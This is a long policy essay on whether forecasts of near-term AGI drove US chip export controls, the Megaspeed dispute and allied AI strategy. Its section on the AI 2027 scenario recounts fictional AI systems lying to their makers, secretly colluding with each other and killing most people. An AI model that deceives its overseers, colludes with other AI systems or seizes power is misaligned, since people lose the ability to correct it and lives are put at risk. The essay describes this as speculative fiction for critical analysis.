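Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who opposes the controls, gives AGI a larger role. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), he traces the policy to two ideas. One, which gained support among AI safety researchers, is compute governance, the proposal to control AI development by restricting hardware. The other is that a country can hold back a rival by withholding "choke point" technologies. Triolo says that safety researchers first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, but that in 2021 and 2022 the focus moved to China, partly out of fear that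 it would reach AGI first.

Triolo says these ideas reached the government through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET's major donors included Open Philanthropy, a foundation linked to the effective altruism movement, which puts great weight on preventing existential risks. He claims that former CSET staff in the White House and the Commerce Department drove the controls and heavily influenced Sullivan.

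The first part of this account fits McGuire's memories, since compute governance is also based on the belief that computing power determines progress in AI. The claim about influence is harder to assess. Triolo was not part of the administration's deliberations, and he does not name the officials or describe their advice. An administration already worried about China and chips would naturally have hired people who had studied both. Funding is weaker evidence still, because researchers need not share a donor's expectations about AGI. Sullivan says he consulted widely, meeting the heads of the leading laboratories as well as technologists sceptical of AI. Memos showing what former CSET staff proposed, and what Sullivan had favoured before he heard from them, would be much better evidence.

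Triolo opposes the controls and Chhabra helped design them, but both play down the official concern about supercomputers for modelling weapons. Triolo writes that the most advanced AI work in China has little to do with such supercomputers. He thinks this undermines the case for the controls, while Chhabra thinks it shows how hard they were to explain. Since the two agree on this despite their opposing positions, weapons modelling was probably not the main reason for the controls.

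### January 2025

By the time Biden announced the AI Diffusion Rule, the heads of AI companies were openly predicting AGI within the next presidential term. A January 2025 article in TIME connects the rule with a belief among "some U.S. officials" that the first superpower to reach AGI would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is more direct evidence than anything from 2022, but the officials are anonymous, and according to the article, they had argued for years that China's access to AI must be restricted. The article also says that OpenAI's o3 and a powerful model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both released over the Christmas holidays, made AGI seem closer and China more competitive, but officials had probably written most of the rule by then. Greg Allen of CSIS told TIME that "it matters a lot" for the United States to reach AGI first, but he was not a government official.

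Other experts explained the rule without appealing to AGI. ChinaTalk's panel discussion of the rule, *EMERGENCY EDITION*, was subtitled "Can Biden Secure the AGI?". But when Schneider asked why the government had been uneasy, the chip analyst Dylan Patel talked about Chinese companies renting processors from American cloud providers and building data centres in Malaysia.

Officials also kept giving military reasons after AGI had become a common topic. In October 2024 the Treasury restricted American investment in Chinese AI and chips. Paul Rosen, the assistant secretary responsible, cited code-breaking computers and next-generation fighter jets, according to Capacity Media's *US Treasury Department restricts US investments in Chinese AI, chips*. Chhabra's account suggests that such statements may be incomplete, but it does not show that Rosen had AGI in mind.

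### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. It reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and denies diverting any of them to China. It says inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers, though none of the three has publicly confirmed that account, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* (2026).

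The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. According to a joint statement by Commerce and the Justice Department, reported in Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* (2026), BIS asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. The departments say Justice later took over the lead in a criminal investigation. If the statement is accurate, Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed when officials began arguing about whether to add Megaspeed to the Entity List.

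That argument started in autumn 2025, according to an Axios report that IBTimes UK summarises. White House and intelligence officials pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act, and he resisted because he feared raising trade tensions with China. In May 2026 Marco Rubio, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, sent him a memorandum on the security concerns. Axios also reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Lutnick about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room on 5 November. The Commerce Department denies this.

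Bessent made the dispute public on 13 November. He said the four agencies that had wanted to list Megaspeed were the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative, but "Commerce has the pen", according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* (2026). The White House had said the day before that it had complete confidence in Lutnick, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. Three days later, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

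These accounts are useful because they come from anonymous officials complaining about a colleague, not from the government's official justification. They describe an argument about diverted chips, espionage and a trade truce, and don't mention when AGI might arrive. But the argument was about listing one company, while the remote-access rule affects the whole industry.

### What triggered the remote-access rule

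BIS said that the Treasury and the NSC wrote the rule, an unusual statement that WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. Rush Doshi, who worked on China at Biden's NSC, said that the controversy around Nvidia's chief executive drove the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Doshi knows how such decisions are made, but he had left the government and did not witness this one. The timing supports him, because the administration released the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping, even though it was trying to preserve a truce.

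But the scandal cannot explain most of the rule's contents. Officials could hardly have written such a long rule in the days after the scandal broke. By late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had reported that a small group in the administration was already working on such a rule. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on the same subject in January. National Law Review traces the problem to the early 2020s, when Southeast Asian countries rose up the list of importers of advanced American chips.

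The rule also deals mainly with renting out computing power, while the government suspects Megaspeed of diverting the chips themselves. The new licence requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion fits the allegations more closely. Morrison Foerster writes that only some parts of the rule were generally expected, so officials may have added to an existing draft. The most likely explanation is that the scandal weakened Commerce's resistance to a rule that other agencies already wanted.

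The main evidence that concern about recursive self-improvement motivated the controls is timing. The AI Futures Project published its latest forecast six days before the rule came out. That was too late to have prompted work that was under way by August, although earlier signs could have worried officials. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not mention self-improvement in its press release. In the rule itself, it expresses concern about what advanced models can do, but this could reflect a fear of self-improvement or an ordinary fear of cyberattacks.

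Congress may obtain better evidence. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal have told Lutnick to preserve his records on Nvidia exports, and he has reportedly agreed to testify on 10 December. But those inquiries are about Commerce, and the people whose expectations matter most worked at the Treasury and the NSC. The rule is easy to explain without assuming that they feared an intelligence explosion, though some of them may have. Chinese companies had been renting American chips for years, and the scandal made it harder for Commerce to object.

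## Short-timeline essays and the officials who read them

In June 2024 and April 2025, former OpenAI employees published two texts that connected short AGI timelines with a contest between the United States and China. Vice President JD Vance said he had read the second, *AI 2027*, but did not say it had changed any decision. His statement is the strongest public evidence that a senior official read either text. Both came out after the October 2022 controls, so neither can be the reason the United States began restricting chips.

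### Counting orders of magnitude

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay in which he calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. According to the New Atlantis article *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, so he had a financial interest in the future he described.

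Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, of "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power counts as a tenfold increase. In the essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimates that GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw computing power as GPT-2 had four years earlier, and that better algorithms added a factor of 10 to 100. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute grew by a factor of 30,000 to 1 million. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student.

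He then extends the trends to the end of 2027. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, each would grow 100-fold over four years, or 10,000-fold combined. His headline figure is 100,000-fold, and the extra factor of ten could come from a $100 billion cluster, which he considers plausible, or from an unusually good algorithmic breakthrough. He argues that a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could produce models as capable as experts with PhDs.

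Aschenbrenner expected a further boost from "unhobbling", which means removing obvious limits on what a trained model can do, for example by letting it use tools or reason step by step. METR found that the basic version of GPT-4 completed 5 per cent of a set of tasks, the version OpenAI released completed 20 per cent, and a version with better training and tools completed nearly 40 per cent. Aschenbrenner expected models to soon be able to work on a problem for the equivalent of months instead of minutes, turning chatbots into something like remote colleagues.

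The figures for computing power are the most solid part of this argument. Aschenbrenner measures ability only by comparing models to students of different ages, and he admits that the comparison is flawed. Another 100,000-fold increase in effective compute might not bring an equally large improvement in the skills that research requires, especially since the models of 2024 could barely do long projects. He also warns that developers were running out of internet text for training, and sees "a very real chance things stall out". He guesses that they will get around the shortage, partly because people in the industry were confident and partly because humans learn far more than models do from the same textbook.

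### From a lead in AI to a lead in weapons

Aschenbrenner expects that once AI can do AI research, hundreds of millions of copies will fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year and produce superintelligence. In a later chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even allow a country to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them.

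Aschenbrenner assumes that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a rival two years behind in AI would be at least 20 years behind in weapons. If AI only doubled the pace of military progress, the same rival would be about four years behind, a much smaller gap than the one in the Gulf War. The case for treating AGI as a military emergency therefore depends heavily on what happens after AGI arrives. Armies also need time to test and build weapons and to train people to use them. Aschenbrenner acknowledges "frictions", but expects robot factories to speed up production enormously.

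He rejects the view that chip controls have taken China out of the race, pointing out that Chinese factories can already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100. He thinks China could also build power stations faster than the United States and steal algorithms from poorly protected American laboratories. His priority is to secure those laboratories, and he predicts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

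Aschenbrenner also wants a large lead for the sake of safety. A two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months without falling behind if its researchers were losing control of their systems, whereas a two-month lead would not. He considers an early treaty with China fanciful, because either side could gain too much by breaking it.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo (formerly of OpenAI), Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The plot depends on how much AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, which the story expresses as a multiplier. With a multiplier of 3, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. *AI 2027* attributes only about half of all AI progress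 to algorithms, so even a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 | China, with 12% of the world's AI computing power, starts to nationalise its AI research |
| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top research engineers | 3 | China steals Agent-2; American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage |
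| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any person | 4 | DeepCent is putting the stolen model to work |
| August 2027 | AI does most of the research | 25 | The United States tightens chip controls and plans for possible strikes on Chinese data centres |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person | 50 | DeepCent is two months behind |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence, if the race continues | Not given | China has asked for a pause and the president has refused |

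In the scenario "AI 2027", a whistleblower reveals in October 2027 that an AI system called Agent-4 may be working against its makers. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it, and "AI 2027" has an ending for each choice.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. American and Chinese AI systems later negotiate a peace that is secretly a deal between the AIs themselves, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers find proof that Agent-4 has been lying and shut it down, while the president gives OpenBrain most of its domestic rivals' computing power to protect the American lead. AI 2027 states that neither ending is a recommendation.

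Aschenbrenner hopes the United States will use its lead to slow down when safety requires it. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain is three months ahead, and its leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning. Even if three months is too short, as Aschenbrenner could reply, leaders who think this way might not be more careful with a longer lead. An official could therefore finish *AI 2027* wanting tighter chip controls, an early treaty with China, or both.

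### What the authors meant by 2027

AI 2027's authors thought AGI had less than an even chance of arriving by 2027. In a note they added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving, were "somewhat longer". The median can fall well after the most likely year because AGI could arrive decades after that year but not decades before it. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, the milestone that Agent-3 reaches in March 2027, was 2030.

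In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when writing began. By publication, then, the scenario's timeline was shorter than its authors' median forecasts.

*AI 2027* separately estimates the pace of events within 2027, when AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything. It calls this pace "roughly our median guess" but says events could move up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end, that year's events would take five years, and governments would have much more time to respond.

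### How far the texts got in government

The evidence about Vance comes from an interview he gave to Ross Douthat of the New York Times in Rome in May 2025 (Catholic World Report, 2025). A few days earlier, Douthat had published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), his conversation with Kokotajlo. Vance told Douthat that he had not listened to it but had read Kokotajlo's paper.

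Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. Officials in *AI 2027* face the same problem, but people worried about China long before the scenario appeared. The scenario may have influenced Vance's answer, or it may have confirmed what he already thought.

Short timelines came up in Congress the following month. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the House select committee on China that his company expected truly transformative AI by the end of 2026. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a country could lose control of an AGI and leave the rest of the world to deal with it. Clark was giving Anthropic's own forecast, which Congress would have heard even if Kokotajlo and his co-authors had written nothing.

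The evidence that officials read *Situational Awareness* is weaker. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), an Axios reporter called it a useful synthesis of what people were saying in Silicon Valley, but said it relied on "lots of speculation and projection". Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media that September, when she held no office and her father was still a candidate. Her post is evidence that the essay reached a future president's family, but not that it reached his staff.

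Similar ideas appear in military writing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, calls for a new philosophy of war so that the "Free World" can win the race to AGI, which might arrive within a decade. Aschenbrenner also uses the phrase "Free World", but it was common among American strategists during the Cold War, so it is weak evidence that the article drew on his work. Publication by a military university's press also doesn't mean that the military has ordered or funded what the article proposes.

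*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Larsen had been executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which advises policymakers in both parties. These contacts provided ways to reach officials directly and make briefings likely, but they do not show who attended or whether anyone changed their mind.

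The official reasons for the chip decisions after May 2025 contain no forecast of AGI. The fictional White House tightens chip controls as AI improves, but the Trump administration loosened them for the H20 two months after Vance's interview and for the H200 that December. Controls tightened in November 2026, amid the Megaspeed scandal.

Officials could also have picked up the main idea elsewhere. In The Cairo Review, Triolo writes that a belief in decisive strategic advantage guides American officials, but he traces the concept to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about it well before ChatGPT. According to TIME, some officials already held this belief in January 2025, three months before *AI 2027* appeared. Kokotajlo had also predicted sweeping controls on AI chips in an earlier scenario, published in August 2021, more than a year before such controls arrived.

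### Sacks's rebuttal and the record since

In August 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said on social media that the "doomer" predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong. He argued that if one company's AI had started improving itself, that company should have pulled far ahead of the others. Instead, he said, the best models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and different models were good at different things.

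Sacks was right that nobody had pulled away, but *AI 2027* had not predicted that anyone would by then. In the scenario, the AI agents of mid-2025 are unreliable, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, and several of them match its older public model in early 2026. OpenBrain's research does not reach triple speed until January 2027. The clustering Sacks described was some evidence that no strong feedback loop was already under way, but it was of little use in predicting whether one would start two years later.

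His post is perhaps more useful as evidence that White House officials knew about predictions of rapid takeoff. The president's main adviser on AI presumably knew about the prediction he was rejecting, and the vice president had said three months earlier that he had read the best-known account of it.

Sacks also had some support from the forecasters themselves. In July 2025 they had announced changes to their model that moved its median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. In December they pushed their dates back further, and replaced a graph on the scenario's website because they had generated the original curve incorrectly. In 2026 they moved the dates earlier.

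The forecasts have shifted much more than events have. In August 2026, sixteen months after publication, the group judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, which put them two to five months behind it. At that pace, the superhuman coder due in March 2027 would have arrived between about June 2027 and January 2028. The more favourable November grade covers only how much AI is speeding up research, so it does not directly update the August one. The group was assessing its own scenario both times.

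The deadline for Aschenbrenner's main prediction is still a year away. The stall he warned about had not happened by November 2026, but GPT-6 could not yet do a researcher's whole job because of its failures at debugging.

### Whether the story is too persuasive

When *AI 2027* came out, Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, said in a newspaper column reprinted as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) that it did not seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. A related objection is that readers will believe a good story more than the evidence warrants. Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true as written, but can make it easier to imagine. A plot with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, has about an 11 per cent chance of happening in full.

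Experts make this mistake too. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though an invasion was only one of the ways a suspension could come about.

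*AI 2027* seems well designed to have this effect. Alexander joined the project to rewrite the material "in an engaging style", and it describes late 2027 as confidently as 2025. Yet the authors consider the first two years far better supported, because they were mostly extending existing trends. From 2027 onwards they were guessing how AI would accelerate its own development, and by October 2027 they were guessing at the strategies of systems more capable than the best human experts. Most of the US-China plot falls in the speculative part. Triolo, agreeing with the writer Jack Wiseman, objects that the leaders in such scenarios are far too relaxed about the other side gaining a decisive advantage. He worries that a government could attack merely because it believed its rival was ahead.

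AI 2027 accepts that its detailed story is unlikely to come true as written. Lifland told AXRP that vague forecasts are more likely to be right, but specific ones are valuable even when they are improbable. AI 2027 compares its scenario to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the script. Concrete predictions also let others check later who was right, and the project offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best competing scenarios.

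This is a good defence of writing the scenario, and the AI 2027 team has followed through by grading it. But the defence does less to protect a busy official who reads the scenario once, as Vance may have when he read it by his own account. Military planners run a war game many times with different assumptions, and the team did something similar in its exercises.

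## Forecasts in US and allied strategy documents

The main strategy papers of the United States and its allies give no arrival date for AGI, unlike the scenario Vance had read, which gave a month for almost every event. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, came closest to giving a date when she said in a May 2025 speech that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year. Other officials assumed that progress would stay fast without saying how fast, planned for several futures, or did not discuss when AGI might arrive. The dates that appear in many of their documents are mostly deadlines for government departments or targets that China has set itself.

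By comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, considers three courses plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off for lack of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate sharply if AI began to speed up AI research. A government that took this range seriously would plan for all three.

### Biden's memorandum and Trump's strategies

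In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, called for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. This deadline was for the government's own preparations, so setting it did not require a view on when AGI would arrive.

President Biden came closer to a forecast in October 2024. In *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) wrote that "predicting technological change with certainty is impossible", but that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating". He listed four: better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to invest, and larger training datasets. Continued growth in training data was already in doubt, since Aschenbrenner had warned four months earlier that developers were running out of internet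 text. Biden concluded only that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose", without saying how powerful or by when.

The memorandum still sets many deadlines, many of them between 30 and 540 days away. It gave the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, 180 days to start testing at least two frontier models before their release. The institute would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and whether it could automate the development of other models with such abilities, which is close to a partial form of recursive self-improvement. Biden did not predict that any model would be able to do this. He asked the institute to report to the president at least once a year. A government that tests regularly can find out that AI research is speeding up without having forecast it, although it may not get much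 warning.

Officials presenting the memorandum to the public were slightly more definite about timing. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) predicts significant effects on national security "in the near future". Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, called American leadership in the most advanced models vital "in coming years". Both phrases are consistent with expecting AGI by 2027 or with expecting only better cyberattacks.

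CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* links the memorandum to the 2022 chip controls. Some allies thought the published military reasons for those controls did not fully justify reversing 25 years of trade and technology policy. According to CSIS, the memorandum gave a larger justification that officials had mostly not stated in public. This fits Chhabra's recollection that language models mattered more to the controls than the official emphasis on weapons suggested. But the larger justification is the strategic importance of frontier AI, which allies could accept without believing that AGI was near.

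The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for global dominance in AI, again without giving an arrival date for AGI. David Sacks, one of the three officials who signed the plan's introduction, rejected predictions of a rapid takeoff the following month, so he had no reason to want a date included. The National Security Strategy of December 2025 grouped AI with biotechnology and quantum computing as fields in which the administration wanted American technology and standards to lead. "Race" and "lead" can refer to reaching AGI first or to selling the most chips and software, and these two aims can conflict when the customer is Chinese.

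### A committee to study AGI

The US Congress has asked the Pentagon for a forecast. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) is part of the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025. It required the secretary of defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, and its members include the deputy heads of the military services.

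The committee must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could enable AGI, and do so "across multiple time horizons". It must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and write a policy for adopting and governing systems that "approach or achieve" it. As part of that work, it must decide how commanders would override such a system and what money, people and infrastructure the department would need.

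Congress requires the committee to cover technologies beyond the approach behind today's language models, including neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain in hardware, and applications of cognitive science. This gives military leaders who doubt that larger language models will ever reach AGI other approaches to study.

The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. The committee will have to choose a definition, and its choice could move its forecast date for AGI by decades, as the wording of questions did in the AI Impacts survey. If the members cannot agree on a definition, each service may use the term differently in the report.

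Congress seems to have become slightly reluctant to use the term "AGI". An earlier Senate bill, with the same deadline and co-chairs, called the body the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The compromise that negotiators from the two chambers published in December changed the name to "Artificial Intelligence Futures". The duties still mention AGI repeatedly, and DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) uses the older term in its headline.

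The committee is a small part of what Congress asked the Pentagon to do about AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count it among the most notable of nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, but many of the others are meant to speed up AI adoption. According to Lawfare, many provisions also focus on current capabilities. The committee's inclusion suggests that legislators did not dismiss AGI as fantasy, but they would probably have given AGI more room in the act if they had all expected it by 2027.

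The committee's authority expires on 31 December 2027, though Congress can extend it. If the committee meets once a quarter, it will have met about seven times by then. That is little time for a body that is supposed to look across several time horizons, especially if AGI arrives in 2047, the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters.

### The intelligence agencies' one-year horizon

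The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), concentrates on threats "primarily during the next year", so it is unlikely to include a forecast of AGI, whatever the analysts believe. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), ODNI calls China "the most capable competitor" and AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", which is a very broad time frame.

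The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* notes that the assessment also refers to 2030, but as the year by which China aims to replace the United States as the world's leader in AI. China could reach that goal with systems far short of AGI, or miss it if an American company built AGI in 2028. ODNI's evidence for AI's importance is that armed forces have already used it in recent conflicts to help choose targets and make decisions faster.

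A one-year horizon is nevertheless starting to cover the shortest forecasts. The AI Futures Project thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. If ODNI keeps to its usual schedule, its next assessment will appear in spring 2027 and cover most of that year, so analysts who took the forecast seriously could discuss it within their normal remit.

### British scenarios and warnings

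British officials have done more of their planning around several possible futures. In 2023 the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. In "AI Disappoints", progress falls short of what people hoped for, while in "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", systems can do almost any intellectual task. The range is about as wide as the one in the International AI Safety Report, published more than two years later.

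The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, mostly publishes measurements. In December 2025 it reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Readers can extend this trend to make their own forecasts, but those forecasts could be wrong.

Ken McCallum, director general of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, was more explicit about declining to forecast in *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025). He raised AI at the end of a speech about terrorism, Russia, Iran and China, saying that MI5 needed to examine "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might escape human control. He mentioned the risk of hype and said, "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios," but argued that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm.

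This argument doesn't depend on when the danger arrives, because McCallum was only asking his organisation to think about it. A few analysts studying autonomous AI are worth paying for even if the danger is fifteen years off or fairly improbable. But diverting half of MI5's investigators from terrorism would be a serious mistake unless the danger were close.

A year later, in his October 2026 speech, McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, whose assessments are meant to "separate the bluster from the realities", according to Anews' *AI could change the stakes on bioweapons* (2026). LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that MI5 will work there with the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. McCallum also spoke of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He said people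 had no historical experience of "facing an actor which is smarter than we are".

He was now talking about something close to superintelligence, but he still gave no date in the passages reporters quoted. The new centre is also only weak evidence that MI5's timelines have shortened, because McCallum had enough present-day reasons for it. MI5 has caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. The misuse that worries him most is help with biological weapons, which has not happened yet. He distinguished between AI passing dangerous knowledge to people who lack the skill to acquire it and AI generating entirely new pathogens. The first could happen long before AI can do most intellectual work.

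The National Cyber Security Centre has made a narrower forecast and given a year for it. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, it judges that by 2028 attackers will likely be using AI to exploit known flaws in old technology, at scale, across critical national infrastructure. British intelligence analysts normally use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 75 per cent. The forecast can be checked against real attacks in 2028, although people could still disagree about what counts as "at scale".

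### Dutch and Japanese reasons for joining the controls

In March 2023, the Netherlands and Japan, which make many of the machines that chip factories depend on, both announced new restrictions on exporting them. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, told parliament the Dutch restrictions were meant to keep the country's goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons of mass destruction, avoid long-term strategic dependencies and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Japan's government said it wanted to prevent military use of its equipment and was not targeting any particular country.

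None of these reasons depends on AGI. But both governments acted after months of American pressure, so a forecast could have influenced them even if no one in The Hague or Tokyo believed it. If American officials pressed harder because they expected rapid progress in AI, the allies' official explanations would not show it, because each government would still have given its own reasons.

### "Already next year"

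Von der Leyen was much more cautious about dates before 2025. In November 2023, she said, "I do not know how close we are to machines that can reason," and added that some people thought they were five years away and others disagreed (*Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit*, 2023). In February 2025, she told an audience in Paris that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025).

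In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* on 20 May, von der Leyen (2025) said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year", using "we" where the forecast had earlier been attributed to "some".

She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU decides its spending years in advance, and she complained that it had committed 90 per cent of the current budget from the start. She cited AI, then storms, floods and heatwaves, as examples of how quickly circumstances change. In the sentence after her forecast, she said it was impossible to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period.

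The case for flexibility requires only that second claim, so von der Leyen's policy did not depend on the forecast she gave as a reason for it. The case would be just as strong if the expected date had moved from 2050 to 2035. It would be stronger if the new date also proved wrong, because a government that keeps misjudging a technology has more need for money it can reassign.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties used a freedom of information request to find out what the forecast was based on. The Commission eventually pointed to statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI (Combs, 2025, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*). In November 2025 a group of scientists wrote to von der Leyen asking her to retract the forecast. The letter had more than 70 signatories (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President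 to withdraw AI comment*), and a week later it had more than 200.

The letter, which peberanek (2025) reposted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, calls the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The criticism of the sourcing is fair. All three men ran companies that gain when governments believe AI is about to become far more capable, and the Commission could easily have also consulted independent forecasts, where it would have found wide disagreement.

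But a source with a stake in the outcome can still be right. By Todd's scoring, the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic about recent progress, while the other groups had been too pessimistic. This suggests that a better-sourced forecast from the Commission could have been too pessimistic, though the scoring covers a short period and different claims, so it doesn't vindicate the Commission. The signatories also object that the executives offered no "formal proof", but no forecast can meet that standard.

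A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The spokesperson told RTÉ that "responsible planning is not guessing the future" but preparing for different scenarios. This position is sensible and close to the British one. But it is hard to reconcile with "we expect this to happen already next year", unless "approach human reasoning" meant something well short of human level, which would make the original statement much less striking than it sounded.

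The prediction is hard to score, even with 2026 nearly over, because its wording is vague. A model can approach human reasoning for many years without reaching it, and von der Leyen named no test. Supporters could point to the researchers in the Cybernews poll who said that AGI already exists, while critics could point to GPT-6's failures at debugging.

In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), two of the signatories, argue that speculation of this kind has entered EU policy. They quote the European Commission's AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". This assumes rapid progress without giving a date, and it may matter more in a policy document than in one line of a speech. The Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) makes the milder claim that AI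 is advancing at "an unprecedented pace". Shrishak and Birhane also quote Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, as saying that machines now surpass people in intelligence, which treats the milestone as already past.

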